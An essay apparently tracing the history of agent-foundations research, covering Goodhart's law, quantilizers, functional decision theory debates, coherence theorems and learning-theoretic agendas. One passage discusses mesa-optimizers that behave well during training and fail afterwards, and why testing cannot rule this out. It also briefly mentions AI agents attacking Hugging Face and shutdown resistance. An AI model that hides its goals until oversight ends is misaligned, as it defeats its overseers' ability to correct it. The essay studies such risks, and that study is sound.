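Regressional Goodhart results from noise. Suppose people's abilities nearly all lie between −3 and 3, and a test adds or subtracts 10 points at random. Someone with an ability of 0 might score 10 while someone with an ability of 1 scores −9, so choosing the highest score would pick the weaker candidate. An examiner who knows how the noise works can correct for it, because a score of 10 almost certainly means an ability of 0, and a score of −9 almost certainly means an ability of 1.

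In extremal Goodhart, a correlation breaks down outside the usual range. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but someone may be extraordinarily tall because of an illness that makes running difficult. In causal Goodhart, someone changes a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, such as by carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. The extremal and adversarial kinds usually appear last as optimisation gets stronger, so a proxy that works well at first may fail later without much warning.

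One way to reduce the extremal kind is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" starts with a range of actions that people trust on average, and chooses at random from the top 1% as ranked by the proxy. If the proxy overrates the trusted actions by 0.1 points on average, it can overrate the chosen action by at most 10 points on average, even if all the error is in the top 1%. But someone has to supply the trusted range of actions, and nothing in particular would lead a quantilizer to build successors that also optimise less.

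A successor could instead learn what people want and judge its plans by its best estimate. It would then have no reason to seize a reward button. But it might give people a drug that makes them want nothing except more of the drug, since that wish is easy to satisfy.

### Optimisers inside the agent

An agent that builds houses might assign the design of the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem optimizes only the stairs, it may spoil the house, but if it has to consider the whole house, the problem isn't much smaller. Demski and Garrabrant think this tradeoff may be manageable when someone designs the subsystems, but they worry more about subsystems that nobody designed.

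Machine learning searches a huge range of possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal, which makes it a "mesa-optimizer". Its goal only has to produce good scores during training. A program trained to make pizza, for example, might come to value kneading dough. In the worst case, the program understands that it is in training and behaves well until training ends. None of the six topics on the 2014 agenda dealt specifically with this problem, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed at length in 2019.

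A simplified example shows why testing can't rule out a delayed failure. Suppose we need a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. So if we can't understand the code, no feasible test can prove that an arbitrary program is safe. This limit on what testing can prove doesn't establish how often training produces such programs, because training doesn't choose arbitrarily among all programs of a given length.

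### Curiosity and deconfusion

Demski and Garrabrant also gave a new reason for working on these questions. They worried that the basic concepts people use to think about agents fail when the agent is part of its world, and that developers who still relied on those concepts would be poorly placed to understand the powerful systems they were building. They did not expect an AI system to cause a disaster because it was bad at counterfactuals.

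They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. An engineer works backward from what a system needs to do, while they worked forward from whatever seemed confusing. They also thought curiosity had a practical advantage. People who need an answer for a particular purpose may accept shaky premises to get on with the job, while curious people are more likely to check them.

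Yudkowsky made a similar argument in an October 2018 dialogue called "The Rocket Alignment Problem". Its characters want to reach the Moon but live in a world without calculus or Newton's theory of gravity. Some of them study how to fire a cannonball so fast that it keeps circling the Earth. Until they understand this, they won't know where to point a rocket, even though they don't plan to travel by cannonball and can't name a part of the rocket that will fail without their research. An earlier essay, "Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory", had used the same analogy to defend work on logical uncertainty.

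The analogy helps explain why a lack of theory may not correspond to any one failure. But it also assumes much of what Dewey doubted, because readers already know that rocket engineers use the laws of motion, and whether an equally useful theory of agents exists is still unknown.

MIRI called this kind of work "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without contradicting yourself, before you try to solve it. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained why MIRI considered it so important and announced that MIRI would no longer publish new results by default. One concern was that a better understanding of intelligence could help people build more powerful AI. Some work on embedded agency remained public, as MIRI noted in its fundraising appeal that year. But the policy made the new approach harder to judge. When researchers choose questions without an application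 in mind, outsiders can judge the choice mainly by its results, many of which MIRI would now keep private.

*What just happened?* (2026) gives a more recent argument against choosing research by its expected impact. The future might go so many ways that researchers can nearly always find one in which their favourite project helps. The essay argues that people at AI companies used such reasoning to justify work that sped up AI in the name of safety. Its author now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of convenient claims about impact, but it doesn't show that curiosity leads to more useful questions.

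### Functional decision theory

Decision theory is a good test of whether a philosophical question belongs at the centre of agent foundations, because philosophers had debated it for decades and could assess MIRI's contribution. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory.

They began with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or can also take a clear box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, while a causal agent takes both and usually gets only $1,000. The two agents choose differently for the same reasons as in the prisoner's dilemma.

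The causal agent does better in the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although giving up doesn't protect it from cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that would leave the $1,000 but go on smoking. They compared the predictor to a second calculator. Two working calculators, even on opposite sides of the universe, will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, because both outputs depend on the same sum. In the same way, the agent's action and an accurate prediction of it both depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. The lesion does not depend on this. The three theories give an action a these values, where U is utility:

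- evidential: the average of U, given act = a
- causal: the average of U, given do(act = a)
- functional: the average of U, given do(output of the decision procedure = a)

Here "do" means setting one variable by hand and updating only the things that depend on it, according to a graph of what depends on what. In the functional agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of the decision procedure:

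- leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent leaves the $1,000. In the smoking problem, changing the output doesn't change the lesion, so the agent smokes.

The functional theory differs from both of the others on Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is right 99% of the time, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal or evidential agent has no reason to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A functional agent pays, and its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.

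The same reasoning applies to a blackmailer who demands $1,000 under threat of $1,000,000 in damage, but only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A functional agent refuses even after receiving the letter, as long as she wrongly predicts payment from fewer than one in a thousand refusers. If her error rate is higher, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and the agent pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares also tried to show that causal agents can make bad choices by their own standards. In one example, Death will come for an agent tomorrow and has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo. Someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. If the agent uses the coin to choose a city, Death can't predict where it will go, and it has a 50% chance of surviving. A causal agent knows that it will die without the coin, but it still refuses to buy it. It treats Death's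 location as independent of its choice, so it calculates that it already has at least an even chance of escaping.

However, the functional theory depends on the graph. Judea Pearl had explained how to learn a graph of causes from observation and experiment, but nobody had an equivalent method for finding what depends on a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Logical counterfactuals therefore remained unsolved, but the functional theory showed how a solution could be used.

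### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), calling some of the theory's recommendations "insane". For example, the theory recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 even if a single payment would save you from ruin and nobody would ever learn of it. Schwarz argued that because you are already being blackmailed, it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay receive fewer threats.

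He admitted that this would not persuade anyone who did not share his intuition, but he also questioned whether functional agents do better. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Following the same theory, he has children and is worse off than a causal agent in his position.

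Schwarz's most technical objection was to supposing that the theory's output differs from its actual output. This supposition is mathematically false, so it raises the same difficulty that leads the proof-based agent to take $5. If a mathematically false supposition implies everything, then supposing that the theory recommends taking both boxes implies that the opaque box is both full and empty.

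One reader replied that with a perfect predictor, a functional agent would never receive the blackmail letter. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are very reliable but occasionally wrong. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was how well agents do in the decisions they face, regardless of how they came to face them.

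The philosopher William MacAskill put the objection more starkly in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, you must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would choose the right one. She would have left the bomb out if she had predicted the left, and she makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion times. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box. MacAskill considered this a violation of the basic principle that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the best one.

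Abram Demski replied in the comments that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem. People who would choose the left box almost always find it empty and save $100, and their chance of burning is one in a trillion trillion. On this view, the unlucky exception has lost a very good bet, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake.

MacAskill answered this kind of defence with an example. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since discovered that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agreed, because the best rule to adopt in advance is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. The two approaches recommend different choices only when your response to information affects how likely you are to receive it, or what happens in the cases where you don't.

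Another commenter found the example somewhat persuasive for people but not for AI. If the predictor works by simulating you, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person might reason that taking the left box does them no harm if they are a simulation but kills them if they are real, so they should take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it scores whole histories of the world without marking any individual as "me". But the commenter saw no reason to build an AI with such selfish values.

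MacAskill also argued that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor could do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. An agent following functional decision theory would presumably treat this as an ordinary correlation and take both boxes. Demski was willing to accept that, but MacAskill thought it weakened the theory, since the original appeal of taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

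It may not be clear when two things run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of answers that would normally be positive and leaves it off negative ones. The calculator is doing ordinary arithmetic if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and computing something else if it doesn't. Its physical workings don't settle which description is right. Demski admitted that logical counterfactuals were a serious problem, but argued that the other theories also face it when the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own actions.

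### Later attempts to settle the dispute

The theory received some attention from philosophers. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but the same disagreements continued. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) points out that people who accept the theory would do badly if a government tortured them for it. A reader replied that one can invent a punishment for following any theory, so theories should be compared only on fair problems.

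Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same reply in 2017. By a fair problem they meant, roughly, one in which the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. They could not define this precisely. For example, suppose someone copies a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, but the functional agent always loses. Demski suggested a narrower setting in which the claim is exact: one player, and a complete tree of possible events with known probabilities. There, the updateless theory picks the plan with the highest expected value at the start. This setting excludes logical uncertainty and other players, the harder cases the functional theory was supposed to cover.

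MacAskill thought the two sides were partly answering different questions, much as Lewis and MIRI had been. He saw no conflict in holding that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that one should become the kind of person who cooperates.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) develops a similar idea. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing blackmail if you can. The essay proposes making one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls the study of what this covers "commitment theory". A person who has made the commitment pays the driver in the city and takes the box with the bomb, but can still call these acts irrational. According to the essay, this framing ultimately fails but makes the recommendations easier to accept. The framing also leaves the problem of counterfactuals unsolved,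 since you still need to know what your commitment would affect when you deal with someone who resembles you but is not an exact copy.

### What an AI designer would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares thought the question mattered especially for AI because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. An AI system's programmers will often act on predictions of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares also described a group of ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000. Agents who follow causal decision theory will stay at home if they expect the others to, while agents who follow functional decision theory will vote if they know that they all reason alike.

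Schwarz had a simpler solution to some of these problems, which was to build a causal agent that cares about others. This works in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Under the payoffs in the 2014 agenda, an agent that values the copy's payoff as much as its own values the outcome at 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so it does better by cooperating whatever the copy does. Copies of an AI system that all want to help the same user already share a goal, so the standard example is less worrying for them than for selfish agents.

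But shared goals don't solve the voting problem, because an agent that expects the others to stay at home still sees no benefit in voting. They don't help against blackmail either, because an agent that cares about its user may be even more willing to pay to protect them. Schwarz suggested giving the agent enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, but the designer would then have a vengeful agent, and its vengefulness could also affect what it does when nobody is making threats.

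MacAskill expected the best program for an AI to be far messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the AI's computing power and surroundings. A designer could, for instance, program it never to pay blackmailers. This rule doesn't require a theory of logical counterfactuals, and it may be enough for the threats that designers can foresee. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people can safely make their general commitment now because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail to exploit them. That may not be true of an AI system if someone already has a copy of its code, so its designers would have to add the rule before they release it.

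Without a theory, designers would have trouble extending such rules to new cases. They could not say in general which other systems are similar enough to count as copies, or which predictions a commitment can influence. If the system could revise its own way of making decisions, they also could not say which revisions to approve. These problems matter most when the system deals with good predictors or near-copies of itself and its designers choose how it makes decisions. The makers of a trained neural network don't write its decision theory, so they would first need to find out how it decides. Researchers later studied this question in language models.

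## 2018 to 2023: Whether agency has a simple theory

Functional decision theory, like most of MIRI's questions, is worth pursuing only if there is something general to find about agency. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that a simple theory can describe intelligence in general. People had long discussed the idea under other names, and according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, they do not even agree on what the disagreement is.

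Ngo compared momentum in physics with fitness in biology. Physicists have precise equations for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important a concept, but biologists cannot write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be more like momentum. They also tend to believe that there is an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm.

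Ngo linked his scepticism about agent foundations to his doubts about this belief. All the intelligence anyone has observed, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy. Human brains cope with many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, but this may not mean that something simple lies underneath, just as an animal's ability to thrive in a new environment doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

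His essay grew out of a conversation about morality in which Ngo said it was fine for people's moral preferences to contain some contradictions. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend expected such a contradiction to break the thinking of a much more intelligent version of Ngo. Ngo thought a far smarter agent could still be a patchwork, as people are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

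Ngo later restated his objection in terms of limits. AIXI and ideal decision theories describe what happens as intelligence increases without bound. Ngo doubted that imagining a perfectly fit organism, one that lived forever or had endless children, would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. He thought "perfect rationality" might turn out to be as meaningless as "perfect fitness".

### How much a rough theory can support

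Abram Demski replied in 2020 that rationality probably was more like fitness than like momentum, but that this hardly affected the case for studying it. Biologists have built a good deal of theory on fitness, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He compared the critics to biologists who saw the similarities between animals but felt no need for a theory of evolution. He also denied that agent foundations was about perfect reasoners. He said the field had inherited them from older decision theory and was trying to make them more realistic, as logical induction does by limiting computation.

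Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the important question was how much people could build on top of a theory. A programmer can write "x + y" in Python without thinking about the machine's circuits. Such abstractions almost never fail, so programmers can build many layers of them to make something as complex as a search engine. Rougher theories support only conclusions that take few steps to reach. For example, knowing about natural selection helps doctors see that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Shah suspected that MIRI's theories would always be rough. They would have to influence machine learning before they could influence advanced AI, and he thought that was too many steps for a rough theory.

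The number of steps matters because if each of five independent steps holds 90% of the time, all five hold only about 59% of the time. Daniel Filan, who described himself as a kind of realist, replied that people can plan for errors if they know how large they are. A computer still works when a few of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for this. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would come with useful error estimates, since theories of deep learning mostly don't.

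Demski suggested that confidence could instead come from the kind of argument computer security experts look for. Such an argument depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and doesn't require predicting exactly what attackers will do. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that a rough theory of rationality would make those assumptions hard to state.

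Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, questioned the original comparison. Physicists, biologists and economists all build successful models from fuzzy concepts, and even momentum is not well defined in every kind of curved space. She compared a theory of intelligence to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Programmers can use complexity theory to learn that a problem is solvable only for small inputs or special cases, even though it doesn't give them the best algorithm.

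The participants also differed on whether the answer should change anyone's research. Filan expected a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, and said that if he was wrong, he would take more interest in experiments on deep learning. Demski would have carried on even if no such theory existed, because he considered alignment close to hopeless without better understanding. Ngo has since come to hold a view very close to the one he criticised. Nobody had a decisive test, and most of the argument was about which older science the new one would resemble.

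### Rice and Manheim's four arguments

Part of the difficulty was that supporters defended the research for different reasons. Issa Rice categorized these reasons in a 2020 post, which became a paper with David Manheim, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). They identified four arguments for MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Adapting Shah's standard, they called a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction or inference, and imprecise otherwise.

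| Argument | What it says about HRAD | Theory it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | It teaches people something useful for AI safety | None in particular |
| Deconfusion | People can't align advanced AI while they are this confused about agency | An imprecise theory, or just less confusion |
| Precise specification | It will let people build an agent from the ground up and understand it | A precise theory that covers at least one advanced AI system |
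| Prediction | It will let people predict roughly what any agent will do | A precise theory that covers every agent |

The first argument is the easiest to defend because it doesn't rank HRAD against other research. Wei Dai, for example, has said only that decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI unsafe. The other three all imply that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment will fail without it.

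The last two goals differ in the same way as "there exists" and "for all". A theory might allow engineers to build one agent they fully understand without helping them understand a neural network that someone else has trained. Kosoy considered the prediction goal too ambitious without some limits on how the agent is designed, because analysing an arbitrary program is almost always intractable. John Wentworth does pursue it, but he means the kind of prediction that statistical mechanics makes about a gas. The laws governing the particles determine the gas's behaviour in principle, but nobody could work out much of interest from them directly.

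Rice and Manheim found that MIRI's researchers had mostly made the deconfusion argument, and that none seemed to have made the prediction argument, although Demski expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up one day. Much of the criticism, however, was about precise theories. Shah doubted that a precise theory existed, and Paul Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey's assessment suggested that even a precise theory might not apply to practical systems.

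The deconfusion argument can do without a precise theory, so these criticisms don't refute it, but it has other weaknesses. Work on machine learning or human psychology might clear up the same confusions, and Ngo doubted that precise mathematics was the best way to reach a rough theory. Shah thought a rough theory of agency would still be too far from real systems to help much. The research might also speed up AI capabilities, a risk that applied to all four arguments. Dai gave this as a reason for having stopped his own work on decision theory.

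### Money pumps and expected utility

People who expect a compact theory can point to a body of mathematics that seems to supply part of one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers these swaps:

1. C for A. The agent prefers C, so it pays $1.
2. B for C. It prefers B, so it pays another $1.
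3. A for B. It prefers A, so it pays a third $1.

The agent now has A again and is three dollars poorer. If it started with $300, it would have nothing left after a hundred rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. An agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

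- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

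The axioms make it possible to measure utility. Suppose an agent prefers cherries to apples and apples to bananas, and we set the utility of a cherry to 1 and of a banana to 0. If the agent is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of a cherry (with a banana otherwise), then an apple has a utility of 0.7.

The utility function is also a very short description of what the agent will do. With 100 outcomes, it consists of only 100 numbers. Listing the agent's choice from every pair of outcomes would take 4,950 entries, and listing its choices between lotteries would take infinitely many.

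Many writers on AI safety combined the theorem with the money pump to argue that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be willing to throw away things it values, and that an advanced AI system would not be willing to throw them away. Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2007. Yudkowsky called these results coherence theorems and compared them to many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. If this is right, even advanced agents that are built very differently will share a simple form.

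### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), pointed out that the form may be too general to tell us anything. Take any policy, however strange. Let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises this function by doing what it would do anyway. A robot that twitches forever therefore maximises a utility function, and so does one whose motors follow a random number generator.

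One reader, who had written about the same construction, noted that the function needs a small fix. Suppose the twitching robot scores 1 for each twitch and its battery will last for 10 twitches. A maximiser would first pause to recharge if that let it score 100, so the function would no longer describe the robot. The fix is to give the robot 0 on every later step once it has done anything except twitch.

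The money pump argument has the same weakness. The agent is wasting money only if it cares about which fruit it ends up with and how much money it has left. An agent that likes trading in circles gets what it wants for its three dollars. Shah also asked readers to imagine a world without chance, where an AI system can foresee everything. Most of the axioms would be irrelevant there, leaving a consistent ranking of outcomes as the main requirement. It would be strange if this requirement alone could show that the AI system was dangerous.

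Most of Shah's critics accepted the mathematics. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. But Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes AI systems to be goal-directed. By this she means that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

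In 2026 Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this in practice. He thought an AI system could in theory prefer circular trades, but that training would remove the preference, because developers train AI systems in environments that grade later results and circular trades make those results worse. Evolution does much the same to animals. He cited the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face as an example of what survives AI training.

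Another participant replied that this was a good argument, but that it came from how developers train AI, not from the theorems. He imagined a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market who don't care about their play money and just want share prices to be rude or funny numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could easily take it from them, and the students wouldn't mind. Someone answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the coherent traders to set the prices. This creates pressure toward coherence by removing the students from the market, but it doesn't show that their choices were mistaken by their own standards.

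A theorem can exclude the trivial cases if it restricts what an agent may care about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth (2024) considered a world without chance and agents that care only about the final state. Such an agent can't value trading for its own sake, so if it trades in circles and ends with less money, we can see it as successful only if we suppose it wanted less money. Calling the result a loss therefore still requires assuming that the agent values its resources.

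### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the other half of the argument, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to loss. He examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses, and neither do the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments, the bookmaker arguments for obeying the rules of probability, do concern losses, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem shows that any policy that isn't strictly worse than some alternative must maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

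Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates the completeness axiom, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser.

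There is a money pump for these agents too. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer these to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may swap again and end up with the egg but without the dollar. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, it has no preference that requires it to make either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar keeps the album instead of swapping it for the egg alone.

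One might worry that this rule would sometimes force an agent to act against its preferences. Thornley proves that it won't, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between P and Q:

1. The rule forbids P because P is worse than X.
2. The agent must therefore take Q. Suppose this goes against its preferences, so that Q is worse than P.
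3. Then Q is also worse than X, by transitivity.
4. Both remaining options are worse than X. But an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

So the situation never arises. Wentworth had earlier suggested a different rule, to trade only for something strictly better. An agent following this rule doesn't lose the dollar, but it can miss a gain. If it starts with the egg, it would refuse to swap the egg for the album, even if it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

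In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms. One of his premises is that a rational agent ignores options it can no longer reach. Thornley's agent violates this premise because it remembers what it turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either.

### Replies to Thornley

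The title annoyed some readers. One critic said that coherence theorems obviously exist, in the sense that they derive properties of an agent from principles, and that hardly anyone had claimed they prove every advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse than it could have in some possible situation. His rule is a counterexample to that claim, whatever the theorems are called.

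The same critic wanted a realistic case of a powerful and useful AI system with incomplete preferences, and another reader offered several. Working out preferences between all options might take too many resources, or the system might learn to imitate people, whose preferences have gaps. Training might also make it fall back on a default in unfamiliar situations.

Charlie Steiner argued that Thornley's agent would come to look like a utility maximiser anyway. Once it has traded the egg and dollar for the album and then refused the egg alone, it behaves as if the album were worth at least as much as the egg and dollar together. After enough such choices, an observer might find no gaps left in its preferences. Thornley had no settled reply and said he planned to work on such worries.

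When another reader objected that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, Thornley returned to the ambiguity in Shah's example. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Coherence arguments can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies what the preferences are about. After that, an observer can find gaps in an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone.

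The rule also has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one commenter asked whether that memory might have a better use. The commenter also doubted that the rule would help among hostile agents, since a sheep can't refuse to be eaten by a wolf. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows its future offers, which few real agents do. But if an agent loses out because it couldn't foresee an offer, its preferences may not be at fault.

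Another disputed assumption, besides completeness, is that an agent stops caring about possibilities its observations have ruled out. A commenter on *why the focus on expected utility maximisers* objected that the usual arguments rely on it. Updateless agents still care about those possibilities, which is why an updateless Alice would keep her low card hidden from Bob.

### What follows for real agents

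These results narrow the use of the coherence theorems. Expected utility correctly describes an agent's choices if the agent cares about outcomes and has complete preferences that meet the other axioms. Whether a particular AI system meets these conditions depends on its training and design. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to expect systems trained for results to avoid obvious waste in the situations that training covers. It gives less reason to expect consistency in situations that training doesn't cover, or where the effort of calculating outweighs the harm of the mistake.

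An AI system could also be dangerous without being perfectly coherent. Thornley's critic pointed out that a system might be consistent about everything except one thing that never comes up, and it would then be as dangerous as a true utility maximiser. So finding a gap in a system's preferences doesn't show that the system is safe. But researchers did later try to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

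The theorems are weak evidence against Ngo's original doubt. A utility function compactly summarizes an agent's choices, but it can assign any number to any outcome, and it doesn't describe how a brain or a network with limited time arrives at those choices. Ngo's doubt was that this process might be too messy for a simple theory.

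## 2018 to 2026: Programmes that ask what agents have in common

While people argued about whether agency has a simple theory, several researchers tried to prove parts of one. They asked what is true of every agent of some broad kind, and mostly left the design of aligned systems for later. Alex Altair, who started the research group Dovetail, set out typical questions in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). He describes optimisation as steering a system into a small part of its possible states. He wants to know how to measure this and how to tell whether a trained network contains an agent. He also wants a proof that anything that optimises well in many worlds must work out which world it is in and act accordingly.

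One reader worried that nobody would know whether such research was making progress. Another replied that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and took about ten years to produce a theory. They added that too much pressure for quick feedback would push people toward whatever is easiest to measure.

### Regret and traps

In her learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, Vanessa Kosoy asks when one can prove that an agent will learn to do well. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, describes the agenda's larger aim as a mathematical theory that covers both people and the AI systems they want. The theory would define what it means for two agents to be aligned, and researchers would use it to derive requirements for training an aligned system. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain that this is largely a problem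 about learning because an AI system that acts for its users has only partial information about their goals, other agents and the world.

The usual measure of success is regret, the reward an agent loses because it doesn't know its environment at the start. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 50% of plays and another pays $1 on 80%. A player who knew this would expect $800 from 1,000 plays. A learner that expects only $770, because it has to find the better machine, has a regret of $30. Theorists usually require regret to grow more slowly than the number of plays. If the regret after T plays is √T dollars, for example, the learner loses an average of 10 cents a play over 100 plays but 1 cent a play over 10,000.

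No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors without knowing which is which. One leads to a room that pays $1 a day forever, and the other to a room that pays nothing and has no exit. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected loss over T days is pT dollars when the left door is the bad one and (1 − p)T dollars when the right door is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so in that case the agent loses at least 50 cents a day on average, however long it runs. In learning theory, a mistake that no later choice can repair is called a trap, and Legg and Hutter's man with the $10 notes had set one.

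Most guarantees assume that there are no traps. This assumption is awkward for AI safety, where people worry most about mistakes they can't undo. In 2019 Kosoy proved a guarantee that doesn't require it, for an agent that can occasionally hand a decision to an adviser who avoids traps.

### Environments that the agent can't represent

Most guarantees also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. This assumption failed for Demski and Garrabrant's coin predictor.

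The assumption is especially hard to meet when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. In that case, if Alice and Bob both use such a strategy, each is wrong about the other. Nobody has found a general and natural class that includes the strategies that learn to do well against all its members, although work on reflective oracles has made some progress.

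One response is to assume nothing about the environment and require only that the learner do about as well as the best strategy in a given set. But this often takes impractical amounts of computation or data.

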